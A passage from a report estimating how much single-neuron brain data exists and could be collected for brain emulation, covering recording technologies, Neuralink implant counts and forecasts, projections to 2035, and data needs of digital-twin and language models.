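The method needs intense laser pulses, however, and most of their energy ends up as heat. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that one pulse per neuron, 1,000 times a second, would put 10 watts into a mouse brain, 250 times the limit. At ten images a second, a typical speed for calcium imaging, the same calculation gives 100 milliwatts, which is still above the limit. Brighter indicators would reduce the heat. Quantum dots, tiny crystals that absorb the pulses far more readily than proteins do, might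 lower it to about 100 milliwatts at 1,000 pulses per neuron a second.

Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) can image the whole brain without surgery. It detects signals from the hydrogen in water, and the hydrogen needs about 100 milliseconds or more to settle between measurements. In that time a water molecule drifts about 37 micrometres, which blurs anything smaller. A cube 37 micrometres wide in mouse cortex contains about five neurons, so even a perfect MRI scanner could not distinguish single cells. Existing scanners have much coarser resolution. One with a very strong research magnet achieved 150 by 150 by 500 micrometres in 200 milliseconds, and a block that size would hold about 1,000 neurons.

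With ultrasound, higher frequencies give finer detail but fade faster. At the roughly 100 megahertz needed to resolve single cells, brain tissue weakens the signal 100,000-fold per centimetre, and bone absorbs even more. At 10 megahertz, the sound loses only about two-thirds of its power per centimetre, but its wavelength is 150 micrometres, and a cube of mouse cortex that wide contains about 300 neurons.

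### From mouse to human

The table scales the mouse calculation up to a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres. The scaling assumes that wire length increases in proportion to brain width and that the heat limit rises with brain weight.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 75 million | 86 billion |
| Volume | 0.42 cm³ | 1,200 cm³ |
| Surface to centre, if the brain were a ball | 4.6 mm | 66 mm |
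| Electrodes needed with perfect spike sorting | 130,000 | 370 million |
| Electrodes needed at 10 neurons each | 7.5 million | 8.6 billion |
| Thickest wire that keeps within 1% of the volume | 0.4 µm | 0.2 µm |
| Heat limit | 40 milliwatts | about 100 watts |
| Minimum data rate | 75 gigabits per second | 86 terabits per second |

Heat limits recording no more tightly per neuron in a human brain than in a smaller one, because a larger brain also has more blood to cool it, although the body would have to get rid of an extra 100 watts. The data would fit through a bundle of optical fibres. Depth is a much harder problem. Infrared light that penetrates 2 millimetres gets almost halfway to the centre of a mouse brain but only 3% of the way in a human one. The microscope that recorded a million neurons in a mouse covered about 16 cubic millimetres. It would take about 26 blocks of that size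 to fill a mouse brain and about 74,000 to fill a human brain, where nearly all of them would be too deep to film.

In people, calcium imaging would also require genetically modifying cells throughout a healthy brain. Sahasrabuddhe and colleagues say this raises serious safety and regulatory questions, and that an implanted imaging system would have to avoid overheating the tissue.

Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that laboratories will be able to map the wiring of ever larger brains, while single-cell recording in those brains "will remain limited for the foreseeable future". They note that no method has yet captured single spikes from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Even in the worm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons, the best recordings cover about half of them for a few minutes in worms held still, according to Schons. In crawling worms the share is below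 a third, because the head swings too fast for software to keep track of the cells.

### Proposed ways round the limits

The review *Multiregion neuronal activity* suggests building several identical microscopes side by side, each filming a million neurons. Together they could sample most of the mouse cortex, though only about twice a second. This would continue the imaging trend for a few more doublings, but it wouldn't help record from deep brain regions or from humans.

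Ultrasound is the most developed alternative for deep recording. Researchers already use it to image brain activity in rodents, monkeys and people, but it tracks blood flow, so the signal is as indirect as that of fMRI. Genetically engineered contrast agents might make the signal more direct, but they would require the same genetic modification that limits calcium imaging. Marblestone and colleagues see more promise in using ultrasound to power tiny implanted sensors and carry their data out, since many 10-megahertz transmitters could work side by side. The sensors would still have to get into the tissue and stay within the heat limit.

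Wires threaded through capillaries could in theory come close to every neuron without piercing the brain, because every neuron lies within about 200 micrometres of a capillary. Some neurons would still be more than 130 micrometres from a wire, too far for an electrode to detect their spikes. The narrowest capillaries are only 3 to 4 micrometres wide, and blocking many capillaries could cause a stroke. Engineers have recorded from inside larger vessels in sheep and people, using stent-like devices that pick up the combined activity of many cells.

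Biohybrid implants use living cells to connect to the brain. In one design, neurons grown in a tiny tube would form synapses deep in the brain and relay its activity to the surface, where light sensors could read it. Kaszás and colleagues report that such implants have carried signals in both directions in a dish and have survived for a month in rodents, where they grew into the surrounding tissue. The implants have not yet detected the activity of the host's own neurons. Another team trained mice to respond to light shone on grafted neurons, which shows that a graft can send signals into a brain but not that it can record the brain's activity.

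An older device, the neurotrophic electrode, has recorded from people. It was a small glass cone containing a growth factor that drew the patient's nerve fibres inside, and one patient could still control a computer with it years after surgery. However, results varied between patients, the device recorded few cells, and US regulators eventually withdrew approval for further implants. Kaszás and colleagues still favour growing connections over inserting electrodes, but expect that turning the biology into practical engineering will take several decades.

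Molecular recording would avoid the wires. Each neuron would carry an engineered enzyme that copies DNA and makes more errors when the cell is active, and researchers would later read the errors as a record of the cell's firing. Marblestone and colleagues found no physical law against this, and it would record from every modified cell at once while producing little heat. But the enzymes fall out of sync within seconds, which blurs the timing. As of 2013, nobody had demonstrated the method in neurons, and it too requires genetic modification.

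The remaining option is to record less and infer the rest from the brain's structure. The best demonstration so far is a 2024 model, described by Schons, built from the wiring of all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. Its activity in response to simulated sugar roughly matched recordings from real flies. It also reproduced feeding and grooming, but only with most of the simulated brain silenced. Zanichelli and colleagues regard the general problem of inferring function from structure as unsolved. Applying this approach to mammals would also require wiring maps made from preserved tissue, and that kind of mapping has its own growth trends.

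## How much has been recorded from people, and what is planned

In people, the limits on wires and heat are still a long way off, because so few people have implants at all. The supply of single-neuron data from humans is the product of three numbers:

neuron-hours = people with implants × neurons recorded per person × hours recorded per person

Human data could grow faster than the five-year doubling time for electrodes suggests, because the supply is a product of factors that can all grow at once. If the number of people and the number of neurons per person each double every five years, their product doubles every two and a half years.

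### People with implants

About 100 people had received long-term implants in or on the cortex by March 2026, according to BCI Intel's *How Many People Have Brain Implants?* (2026), an unofficial online tracker. The Debrief reported fewer than 100 in 2025. The tracker counts published research programmes, so it may miss some company trials, particularly in China. Its total is cumulative, so it includes people who may no longer use their implants.

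More than 200,000 people have electrodes in their brains, including those with medical stimulators. Most of these devices treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. Some also sense brain signals to adjust the pulses, but they pick up the combined activity of many cells rather than of individual cells.

Most of the recent growth comes from Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain implant company, which is testing its device in people with paralysis. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics*, a tally kept by fans, lists 3 people who received the implant in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reports that in November 2026 the company gave its total as "30+ participants". Neuralink therefore added at least 11 people in about eleven months of 2026, which may be no faster than in 2025.

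Other companies have contributed little single-neuron data so far. Synchron had implanted its device in 10 people by March 2026, but the device sits in a blood vessel, too far from individual neurons to tell them apart. Precision Neuroscience has recorded from more than 100 people, but only during surgery. Paradromics implanted its first device in a person in 2025 and received permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a trial, according to *Neurotechnology in 2025*.

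### Neurons per implant

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, 16 on each of its 64 flexible threads. Zou, Sehgal and Sundar (2025) write in *Neuralink*, a company profile published by the venture capital firm Contrary, that each electrode can detect a few neurons. One neuron per electrode, or about 1,000 per person, is therefore a reasonable estimate for an implant that works as intended.

About a month after surgery, roughly 85% of the threads in Neuralink's first patient had partly slipped out of the cortex. If those threads no longer detected single neurons, about 150 working electrodes remained. Neuralink's engineers changed the software to track *spike band power*, the average activity of many nearby neurons within a range of frequencies, instead of individual spikes. The patient regained control of the cursor and eventually did better than before.

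This solved the patient's problem, but individual neurons can't be distinguished in a recording of spike band power, so strictly it adds nothing to the count of neuron-hours. A company's needs can differ from those of someone building a brain model. Neuralink needs a signal that moves a cursor reliably, and it has little commercial reason to isolate single neurons if an average works as well.

The implant also discards most of what it measures. It samples each electrode about 20,000 times a second at 10 bits per sample, which comes to 205 megabits per second across all electrodes, or 92 gigabytes an hour. Sending all of that would use too much power and produce too much heat, so a chip in the implant detects the spikes and transmits only a short summary of when and where they occurred. Because the raw signals are never transmitted, researchers can't reanalyze them later with better spike-sorting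 software.

Academic implants usually have fewer electrodes. In the BrainGate2 trial, a man with the paralysing disease ALS has used an implant at home for more than two years, producing about 56 words a minute with up to 99% accuracy. *Neurotechnology in 2025* gives the size of his implant as 256 neurons, but 256 is probably the number of electrodes.

BISC, a paper-thin chip developed by a group of American universities, has 65,536 electrodes but can record from only 1,024 at a time. It also lies on the surface of the brain, where single neurons are harder to detect. Neuralink aims for up to 16,000 channels, which would be a real 16-fold increase if each channel had its own electrode in the tissue. Zou and colleagues give no date for this target. A 16-fold increase is four doublings, which would take about 20 years at the historical pace for electrodes.

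Implants can last a long time. A group at the University of Pittsburgh spent up to ten years following five people with electrode arrays in the part of the cortex that processes touch. About 60% of the electrodes still worked after a decade, a loss of about 5% a year. The group used the arrays to stimulate the brain, so the result doesn't show that the electrodes could still record single neurons.

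### Hours of use and hours of data

Implants have improved on laboratory recordings most in the third factor. In September 2025 Neuralink announced that its 12 users had spent a total of 2,000 days with the device and used it for 15,335 hours, according to Wccftech. That is an average of 7 hours and 40 minutes a day per user. The surgery dates in ElonX's list also add up to about 2,000 days, so the average seems to include every day since surgery, including recovery. The Neuropixels sessions in patients described earlier lasted 10 to 20 minutes.

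At one neuron per electrode, 15,335 hours would be 15.7 million neuron-hours, almost five times the 3.3 million that Mineault and colleagues counted in public archives of animal recordings. With only 150 working electrodes per person, it would be 2.3 million neuron-hours. If the number of users rose steadily after the total reached 15,335 hours, and daily use per person stayed the same, the total would have reached roughly 90,000 hours by November 2026, or about 90 million neuron-hours at one neuron per electrode.

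These are upper estimates of the data available for training a model. Neuralink reported hours of use, which may be much higher than the hours of recordings it has stored, and outside researchers can't download the data from a public archive.

The recordings also cover very little of the brain. ElonX gives the location of eight of the implants, all in the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand. Participants mostly use them to move a cursor. So far, each additional user has added more hours of recording from the same small area.

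### The Stanford digital twin and other scanning projects

Scanners can cover the whole brain without surgery, and some researchers hope that enough scans will make up for their lack of detail. On 2 November 2026, Stanford University's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced the Stanford Digital Brain Project, which aims to build a digital twin of the human brain. The team plans to collect about 14,000 hours of data from roughly 100 people over five years, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Private donors are paying for the project, and Stanford declined to disclose how much.

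The team will use two kinds of scanner. One is an fMRI machine with a very strong magnet (7 tesla), which can locate activity to about a millimetre but follows it only slowly. The other is a wearable helmet for magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the faint magnetic fields from electrical currents in neurons. It can follow changes from one millisecond to the next but locates their sources poorly. Seda Akibiyik, who works on the project's data collection, told the *Stanford Daily* that "if you use only one, you're losing out on important aspects" (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

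Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten experimental campaigns, each adding a different area of mental function. In the first, participants will watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The team will use the two scanners one after the other, so the model will have to combine precise locations from one session with precise timing from another.

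The institute calls the project's most ambitious idea the super-resolution hypothesis. The team proposes that if a model has to match the fMRI data, the MEG data and the participants' behaviour at once, it will give a finer picture of brain activity than either scanner provides, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings".

If this worked, it could greatly increase the amount of human data, because hospitals could scan thousands of volunteers who would never agree to surgery. But there is strong reason to doubt it, because each one-millimetre point in an fMRI image averages tens of thousands of neurons, whose firing could produce the same average in many ways. MEG adds timing but doesn't show which neurons fired. The added constraints may still narrow the possibilities enough to predict the activity of larger groups of cells. The team plans to test the model on conditions left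 out of its training and on other laboratories' data. Those tests would have to include recordings from inside the brain to support the hypothesis.

The planned dataset is also small compared with implant data. It comes to about 140 hours per person over five years, which an average Neuralink user reaches in 18 days. The total of 14,000 hours is slightly less than Neuralink's first 12 users had accumulated by September 2025. Chan reported that, as of 11 November 2026, the team was still waiting for an ethics board to approve recruitment.

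Neuroscientists disagree about what such models are good for. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports on an exchange between Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault over whether a model that predicts brain activity also explains how the brain works, and whether explaining it requires a model of the body. For a low-fidelity emulation, the question about the body matters more than the one about explanation. The emulation has to act like a person whether or not anyone understands why, and a model trained on people in scanners has little data about how they move through the world.

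"Digital twin" can also mean different things. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) uses the term for a recreation of a single brain that can learn and adapt like the original. The Stanford team intends to train its model on data from many people, mainly to study the brain and test treatments. That model would be closer to a model of brains in general than to an emulation of one person.

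A similarly named project, funded by Meta, will triple its budget from $5 million to $15 million, Rothschild Hospital Foundation's *The Digital Brain Project* (2026) announced in July. The foundation chose nine teams from 58 applicants to record people playing games and solving problems in scanners, and each team will receive up to $500,000. It aims to build the largest collection of human brain activity recorded during natural tasks, and to make it public. Like the Stanford data, these recordings will add many hours but no neuron-hours.

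### How Neuralink's forecasts have turned out

Growth in single-neuron data from people therefore depends mostly on implants, and Neuralink has published several forecasts or shown them to investors. *The costs behind Elon Musk's Neuralink clinical trials* (Becker's Spine) reports that in 2023 the company planned 11 operations in 2024, 27 in 2025, 79 in 2026 and 499 in 2027, rising to 22,204 by 2030. In 2024, when two people had the implant, Musk wrote that millions could have it within ten years, according to Teslarati. In January 2025 he expected about 20 to 30 more people to receive it that year, according to Bloomberg's *Musk says Neuralink implanted third patient with brain device* (2025).

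That July, Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, set a goal of at least 20 people by the end of the year, according to *Neurotech Notables #36*. It also cites Bloomberg's report that new investor documents projected 2,000 operations a year by 2029. The same documents projected 20,000 a year by 2031, according to Reuters' *Neuralink targets $1 billion revenue by 2031, Bloomberg News reports* (2025).

| Forecast made | Forecast | Outcome |
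|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 people in 2024 | 3 |
| 2023 | 27 people in 2025 | 16 |
| 2023 | 79 people in 2026 | At least 11 by late November |
| January 2025 | 20 to 30 people in 2025 | 16 |
| July 2025 | At least 20 people in total by the end of 2025 | 19 |
| 2023 | 499 people in 2027 | Open |
| July 2025 | 2,000 people a year by 2029 | Open |
| July 2025 | 20,000 people a year by 2031 | Open |
| 2024 | Possibly millions of people within ten years | Open |

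Neuralink's forecasts for a few months ahead were nearly right, but its longer forecasts were far too high. By the end of 2025 it had implanted half as many people as its 2023 plan called for. By late November 2026 it had implanted 30 people or slightly more, about a quarter of the 117 planned by the end of that year. The plan required the number of operations to triple each year, but the actual number may not have risen since 2025.

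Neuralink prepared the longer forecasts for investors, who had a reason to pay more for a company that expected to grow fast. Going from about 15 operations a year to 2,000 by 2029 would mean doubling the pace every five months. The company would also need approval to sell the device. In November 2026 the FDA allowed it to begin a pivotal trial, the kind of study companies use to support an application for approval. Neuralink has not announced the trial's size or length, and Silverman notes that even a successful trial would not guarantee approval.

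Some of the planned implants might not produce much useful data either. Medical Device Network reports that Neuralink expects to launch Blindsight, an implant for blind people, in 2030 and eventually perform 10,000 Blindsight procedures a year. The device stimulates the visual cortex to create images, so recording is not its main purpose.

### From 1,000 people to one hour of a whole brain

Suppose that 1,000 people had implants, each with 1,000 channels that recorded one neuron apiece, and that they recorded four hours a day for a year:

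1,000 people × 1,000 neurons × 4 hours × 365 days = 1.46 billion neuron-hours

That would be more than 400 times the animal data in Mineault and colleagues' count, and it would require more than 30 times as many people as Neuralink has implanted so far. Four hours is about half the daily use the company reports, which allows for some hours not being stored.

Recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain for one hour would produce 86 billion neuron-hours of data. The year of recording from 1,000 people equals 61 seconds of such a recording, and at that rate, matching the full hour would take 59 years.

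Although the totals would be equal, the data would be very different. A 61-second recording of a whole brain would show how all its regions interact, but only during whatever the person was doing in that minute. The recordings from 1,000 people would cover 1,460 hours of each person's life, including many different activities, but only about one neuron in 86 million. They would show a lot about how a small patch of cortex behaves, but almost nothing about how it works with the rest of the brain.

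### Two projections to 2030 and 2035

If 30 people each have 1,000 recorded neurons and four hours of stored data a day at the end of 2026, the projection starts from about 44 million neuron-hours a year. This excludes academic trials, whose implants generally record fewer neurons.

The low projection assumes that the number of people doubles every three years and the number of neurons recorded per person doubles every five. The first rate means 11 or 12 new people a year until 2030, about the pace of 2026, and the second means that electrodes keep improving as they have in the past. Together, the two rates double the annual supply every 1.9 years.

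In the high projection, the number of people doubles every year and the number of neurons per person every two years, so the annual supply doubles every eight months. Implants would reach Neuralink's goal of 16,000 channels in 2034. Both projections keep daily recording at four hours, because extending it to 24 hours would give only a one-time sixfold increase in supply.

| End of year | People with implants | Neurons per person | Neuron-hours per year | Total added since 2026 |
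|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 1,000 | 44 million | – |
| 2030, low | 76 | 1,700 | 190 million | 400 million |
| 2030, high | 480 | 4,000 | 2.8 billion | 2.7 billion |
| 2035, low | 240 | 3,500 | 1.2 billion | 3.2 billion |
| 2035, high | 15,000 | 23,000 | 510 billion | 490 billion |

By 2030, the high projection's total would be about seven times the low one's, and each would be equivalent to at most two minutes of recording from a whole brain. By 2035, the high total would be about 150 times the low one, with the low total equivalent to just over two minutes of whole-brain recording and the high total to almost six hours. The annual supply would pass the 1.46 billion in the earlier example in 2030 on the high projection and in 2036 on the low one.

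For 2030, the low projection looks more likely. To meet the high one, Neuralink would have to go from adding perhaps 15 people a year to adding 240 in 2030 alone, possibly before it has permission to sell the implant. The outcome for 2035 is much less certain. If regulators approve the device around 2029, the number of users would no longer depend on the size of clinical trials and could rise sharply. Neuralink's own plan is even more optimistic, with 20,000 people receiving implants in 2031. If each had 16,000 working channels, they alone would produce 470 billion neuron-hours a year, close to the high projection's rate for 2035.

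All these figures assume one distinguishable neuron per channel. If only 15% of the electrodes kept a usable signal, as may have happened in the first Neuralink patient, every total would shrink almost sevenfold. That would delay each milestone by about five years in the low projection and by less than two in the high one.

Most of the growth in the high projection also comes from adding people, which enlarges the pool of data without adding anything about a particular person. Someone with 1,000 recorded neurons produces 1.46 million neuron-hours a year. Even with the 23,000 neurons per person projected for 2035, that person would produce 33 million. A low-fidelity emulation models one individual, so the pool's usefulness depends on how much a model can learn about that person from recordings of other people.

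## How much neural data an emulation-like model would need

Researchers haven't agreed on how much neural data an emulation-like model would need, and they don't know how much it could learn about one person from recordings of other people. Their proposals require vastly different amounts of data because they have different aims. The most demanding is to record every spike in a whole brain. A less demanding one is to record samples of neurons from many people and train a model to fill in the rest. The least demanding is to adjust an existing language model with data from one person.

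### Every spike from every neuron

A complete recording would need the bandwidths given earlier for whole mouse and human brains. Schons states both figures correctly in words but puts the wrong powers of ten next to them.

| Recording | Calculation | Samples per second | Schons's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the 1980s | 5 × 200 | 1 × 10<sup>3</sup> | 10<sup>3</sup> |
| Calcium imaging today | 1 million × 20 | 2 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> |
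| Whole mouse brain | 70 million × 200 | 1.4 × 10<sup>10</sup> | 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion × 200 | 1.72 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 10<sup>12</sup> |

The label for the human requirement is too low by a factor of 17. The label for today's imaging is also too low, so the labels still give roughly the right gap between today's recordings and the goal. They give a gap of a thousand-fold for the mouse and a million-fold for the human, while the correct figures are 700-fold and 860,000-fold.

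These figures are rates, so the total amount of data also depends on how long the recording lasts. One way to estimate the length needed is to compare the number of samples with the number of model parameters they must determine. Schons writes that a fairly simple model of a neuron has 100 to 10,000 adjustable parameters. An hour at 200 samples per second provides 720,000 samples per neuron, or at least 72 for each parameter. Recording every neuron in a human brain for that hour would produce 62 petabytes at one byte per sample.

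However, an hour would probably be far too short. Successive samples from a neuron are often nearly identical, some neurons hardly fire in an hour, and a person uses only a fraction of their knowledge and skills in that time. Zanichelli and colleagues also point out that passive recordings often fit more than one set of parameters. Two neurons that always fire together might be connected, or a third neuron might be driving both. To find out which, researchers have to switch particular neurons on or off and watch how the others respond.

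A recording would meet this target if it captured single spikes from more than 90% of a brain's neurons at once, the threshold Zanichelli and colleagues use. To show that a model built from such a recording is an emulation, they also call for tests of how well it predicts normal activity, how it responds when researchers disturb particular neurons, and how it behaves when connected to a body.

Even a very good model might not match the original brain for long. Mineault and colleagues compare the problem to weather forecasting, where small errors grow until a detailed forecast is useless, although the climate remains predictable. They suggest checking a model's detailed predictions over short periods and only its overall patterns of activity over long ones.

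### Why a sample of neurons might be enough

A complete recording may be unnecessary because neurons don't act independently. If the activity of a hundred neurons always rises and falls together, recording one of them reveals most of what the others are doing. Neuroscientists describe this redundancy using the *dimensionality* of brain activity, which is roughly the number of separate patterns needed to reconstruct it.

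Mineault and colleagues estimated dimensionality from existing recordings. They found about 30 dimensions in the worm *C. elegans*, a tenth of its neuron count, and hundreds in the larval zebrafish. They had to extrapolate for the mouse, and different datasets gave figures from about 10,000 to about 1 million. The higher figure is only 1.4% of the mouse's neuron count of 70 million.

These estimates may be too low. An animal that does little during an experiment produces fewer patterns than its brain can, and a short recording captures fewer of them. The estimates also kept rising as the researchers included more neurons, in proportion to the neuron count raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.91.

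The human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain. If the same powers applied between species, human brain activity would have 35 to 650 times as many dimensions, or between 350,000 and 650 million. This is a very rough extrapolation, because the powers describe how the number of dimensions grows as researchers record more neurons from the same animal. It also gives only a minimum for the number of neurons to record, since a sample can't reveal more independent patterns than it has neurons.

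The data requirement also depends on how long each neuron is recorded. The best evidence comes from *sensory digital twins*, models that predict how neurons in a sensory area respond to images or sounds. Mineault and colleagues combined ten studies of vision to estimate how much recording a model needs to explain 80% of the variation in a neuron's responses, excluding random noise. They estimated 3 hours for the first stage of the visual cortex in macaques, 8 hours for the same stage in mice, and 26 hours for V4, a later stage in macaques.

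Multiplying the 350,000 to 650 million neurons by 3 to 26 hours gives a requirement of 1 million to 17 billion neuron-hours. The low end is less than a third of the animal data already in public archives, and Neuralink's users may have produced more than the low end too. But almost all their data comes from one small part of the motor cortex, whereas this estimate assumes a sample spread over the whole brain. The high end equals about 12 minutes of recording from every neuron in a human brain.

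### What models gain from pooled recordings

The case for pooling data from many individuals rests on how digital twins work. A typical one has a *core*, which turns an image into a set of features, and a separate *readout* for each neuron, which combines those features to predict how strongly the neuron will fire. All the neurons share the core, so recordings from different animals can help train it. Mineault and colleagues found that two formulas fit the results of an earlier study of mice very well:

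share explained = *C* × *S*(*a* log *t* + *b* log *C* + *c*)

*C* = *S*(*a*<sub>core</sub> log(*t* × neurons) + *c*<sub>core</sub>)

Here *t* is the recording time for each neuron, *C* is the largest share of the variation that the core can explain, and *S* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the first formula, the share explained never exceeds *C*, so recording one neuron for longer can't make up for a poor core. In the second, the core improves with *t* × neurons, the total number of neuron-hours in the pool.

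The core improves much more slowly than the readout. The fitted value of *a* was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. An improvement that takes twice as much data for the readout would therefore take about 180 times as much for the core.

However, once a good core is trained, a new individual needs much less recording. Wang and colleagues, cited by Mineault and colleagues, trained a core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice. With that core, 16 minutes of recording from a new mouse gave predictions as good as 76 minutes without it. This result is the strongest evidence that recordings from other individuals can replace some of the data from the one being modelled.

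Recent studies have used much larger datasets. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on more than 150 billion samples from 2.3 million neurons in the visual cortex of 73 mice. They recorded 6 to 14 images of neural activity per second, so the dataset contains 3 to 7 million neuron-hours, about one to two times as much as all the public animal data counted in 2024. The mice ran on a wheel with their heads held still while they watched films and images.

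*iBrain* (2026) describes a model trained on up to 7,160 hours of recordings, then tested on two standard datasets from monkeys making arm movements. Half of the training recordings were of spikes, and half were of signals from electrodes inside the skull that pick up many cells at once. The table shows what both projects gained from more data. For the mice, the table compares models that all have 5 million parameters.

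| Project | Increase in data | What the model predicted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willeke and colleagues | 8 to 323 sessions | The next second of activity, from past activity | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Willeke and colleagues | 8 to 323 sessions | The same, when also shown the film | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Willeke and colleagues | 8 to 323 sessions | Running speed, pupil size and gaze | 0.59 | 0.69 |
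| *iBrain* | 500 to 7,160 hours | First monkey dataset (MC-Maze) | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| *iBrain* | 500 to 7,160 hours | Second monkey dataset (Area2-Bump) | 0.887 | 0.903 |

The accuracy figures are correlations for the mice and shares of variance explained for the monkeys, so only the changes within each row are comparable. The gains are small, since a fortyfold increase in sessions is 5.3 doublings and each doubling raised the correlation for future activity by less than 0.01. Larger models did somewhat better, but the improvement nearly stopped above 80 million parameters. Willeke and colleagues conclude that a lack of data now limits these models more than a lack of computing power.

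Willeke and colleagues' best model predicted the next second of activity from past activity alone with a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation. Neurons are noisy, so no model could reach 100%, and they didn't adjust for this. They have found only steady improvement so far, but they suggest that larger and richer datasets might produce sudden new abilities, as has happened with language models.

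More hours of similar recordings may not help much. The gains in *iBrain* shrank after 2,000 hours, possibly because recordings from the same subject and session repeat much of the same information. Willeke and colleagues also cite Ye and colleagues (2025), who found that differences between electrode recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys and people limited what a model could gain from more data, and that training on a large pool didn't fully solve the problem. *BrainWideBench* (2026), a set of tests for models of many brain regions, similarly cautions that activity varies so much between individuals that patterns learned from one animal are hard to apply to another without further training.

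Researchers disagree about whether to record more people or to record each person for longer, as *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) describes. Bomatter and Gouk found that adding participants improved models of EEG more than adding hours per participant, while a study of decoding images from brain signals found that the amount of data per person may matter more. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) cites evidence that favors more data per person, but reports that a readout shared between subjects can sometimes perform as well as separate readouts while using a tenth as many parameters.

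The disagreement affects how useful future implant data will be, because much of its growth may come from adding people. If hours per person matter more than the number of people, data from many more people would help only slightly in modeling any one person.

### Why these results may not apply to thinking

Almost all of this evidence concerns seeing or moving. These abilities are the easiest to study because researchers can control what an animal sees and measure how it moves. Researchers have no comparable record of what someone is remembering or planning. In macaques, the recording time needed per neuron rose almost ninefold between the first stage of the visual cortex and V4. Areas involved in reasoning might need much more recording time than V4, or the trend might not continue.

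Most of the digital twins were also tested on images similar to those used in training, which Mineault and colleagues call a best-case scenario. Their estimates apply to static models. A model that learns, or one fitted to a particular individual, would probably need more data, but they consider the amount hard to forecast.

Predicting the next second is also easier than running independently. During a test, the model predicts from real brain activity. An emulation would have to continue from its own predictions, so its errors could accumulate.

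A shared core may also work less well for personality than for vision. Two mice probably process edges and movement similarly, so a new mouse mainly needs new readouts. People's values and habits of thought may differ in ways that a shared core can't represent. If so, the reduction from 76 minutes to 16 would not apply to the parts of a person that matter most for AI safety.

A convincing test of the pooled approach would leave whole people, brain regions and tasks out of the training data. Researchers would train the model on the pooled data, adapt it to a new person with a limited amount of recording, and see whether it predicted that person's brain activity and behaviour in tasks that nobody in the pool had done.

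To evaluate behaviour, Mineault and colleagues favour the *embodied Turing test*, which Zador and colleagues proposed. A simulated animal passes if a judge can't distinguish it from a real one in a virtual environment. A simulated beaver, for example, would have to do what beavers typically do, but not exactly what one real beaver would have done. That standard suits a model of people in general, but a model of a particular person would also have to predict that person's choices better than the general model does.

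### Adjusting a language model with data from one person

A language model already captures much of how people write and reason, so it might need brain data only for what their words leave out. Mineault and colleagues give the clearest estimate of how much, recommending that a few people be recorded for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, to improve large existing models. Each person needs this much recording because brain signals are noisy.

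Existing projects have recorded people for that long. The Courtois Neuromod project scanned people while they watched six seasons of the television series *Friends*, about 50 hours in all. The Stanford project plans to collect more than that from each participant. The main uncertainty is therefore whether such data would make a language model more like the person recorded.

Other proposals are less specific. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* (2023) summarizes ideas from 16 researchers and specialists. One idea was to infer human values from an "extremely large corpus" of brain data, and another was to steer a model with recordings of people thinking about good things. The workshop ranked the ideas by cost, feasibility and development time but did not estimate how much data they would need.

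The low-fidelity mouse upload proposed at the 2023 workshop would use video and audio of the mouse's life, but no recordings of its brain activity. According to Foresight Institute's *Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads* (2023), a scan of the mouse's brain wiring would help check whether the resulting network was equivalent to the animal, and the team might scan only selected parts in high resolution to save data. Two years of continuous filming would produce about 17,500 hours of video. The Foresight Institute workshop report gives a cost of roughly $10 million for a mouse, and the proposal doesn't say how the method would scale to a person.

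Experiments that train AI models on brain data have had mixed results. Moussa and colleagues, cited by Mineault and colleagues, adjusted three families of speech models using fMRI scans of people listening to stories. The models became better at speech recognition and at identifying types of sentence. Another team tried to adjust language models with scans of people making moral decisions, which is much closer to what AI safety would need, but found no effect. Mineault and colleagues think the team may have had too little data.

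They also simulated the problem with two artificial networks. The first stood in for the brain and had learned to recognize patterns even when they were altered to fool it. The second learned from the first. With the least training data, the second network identified 45% of altered patterns correctly when trained only on the first network's answers, and 62% when also trained to match the first network's internal activity. This supports the idea that a model could learn something from brain data that it wouldn't learn from behaviour alone. However, training directly on altered patterns worked better, at 68%. In a similar test with photographs, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and eventually disappeared as the researchers added noise to that activity, and real brain recordings are noisy.

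### Whether brain data is worth more than behaviour

Asking someone questions is much cheaper than scanning them, so brain data is worth collecting only if it provides something their answers don't. Mineault and colleagues compare how much information the two carry. Speech carries about 39 bits per second, while many other kinds of behaviour carry at most about 10. The best decoders they list extract about 7 bits per second from fMRI and 13 from electrodes in the cortex. At those rates, 100 hours in an fMRI scanner would provide as much information as about 18 hours of talking.

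The comparison is somewhat unfair to brain data, because the decoders were used to recover only particular messages, such as words the person was hearing or trying to say. A recording might also contain information about how someone reached a decision. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) argues that AI models lack some human abilities because their training data consists mostly of the results of thinking and reveals little about the process. The paper recommends combining brain recordings with behavioural data, but also proposes tracking people's eyes and asking them to think aloud, neither of which requires brain recordings.

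Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow (2026), in *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?*, tried to calculate an exchange rate. They asked how many extra examples of a task would improve a model as much as a given number of brain samples. In their simplified model, when there are already many task examples, the answer is approximately:

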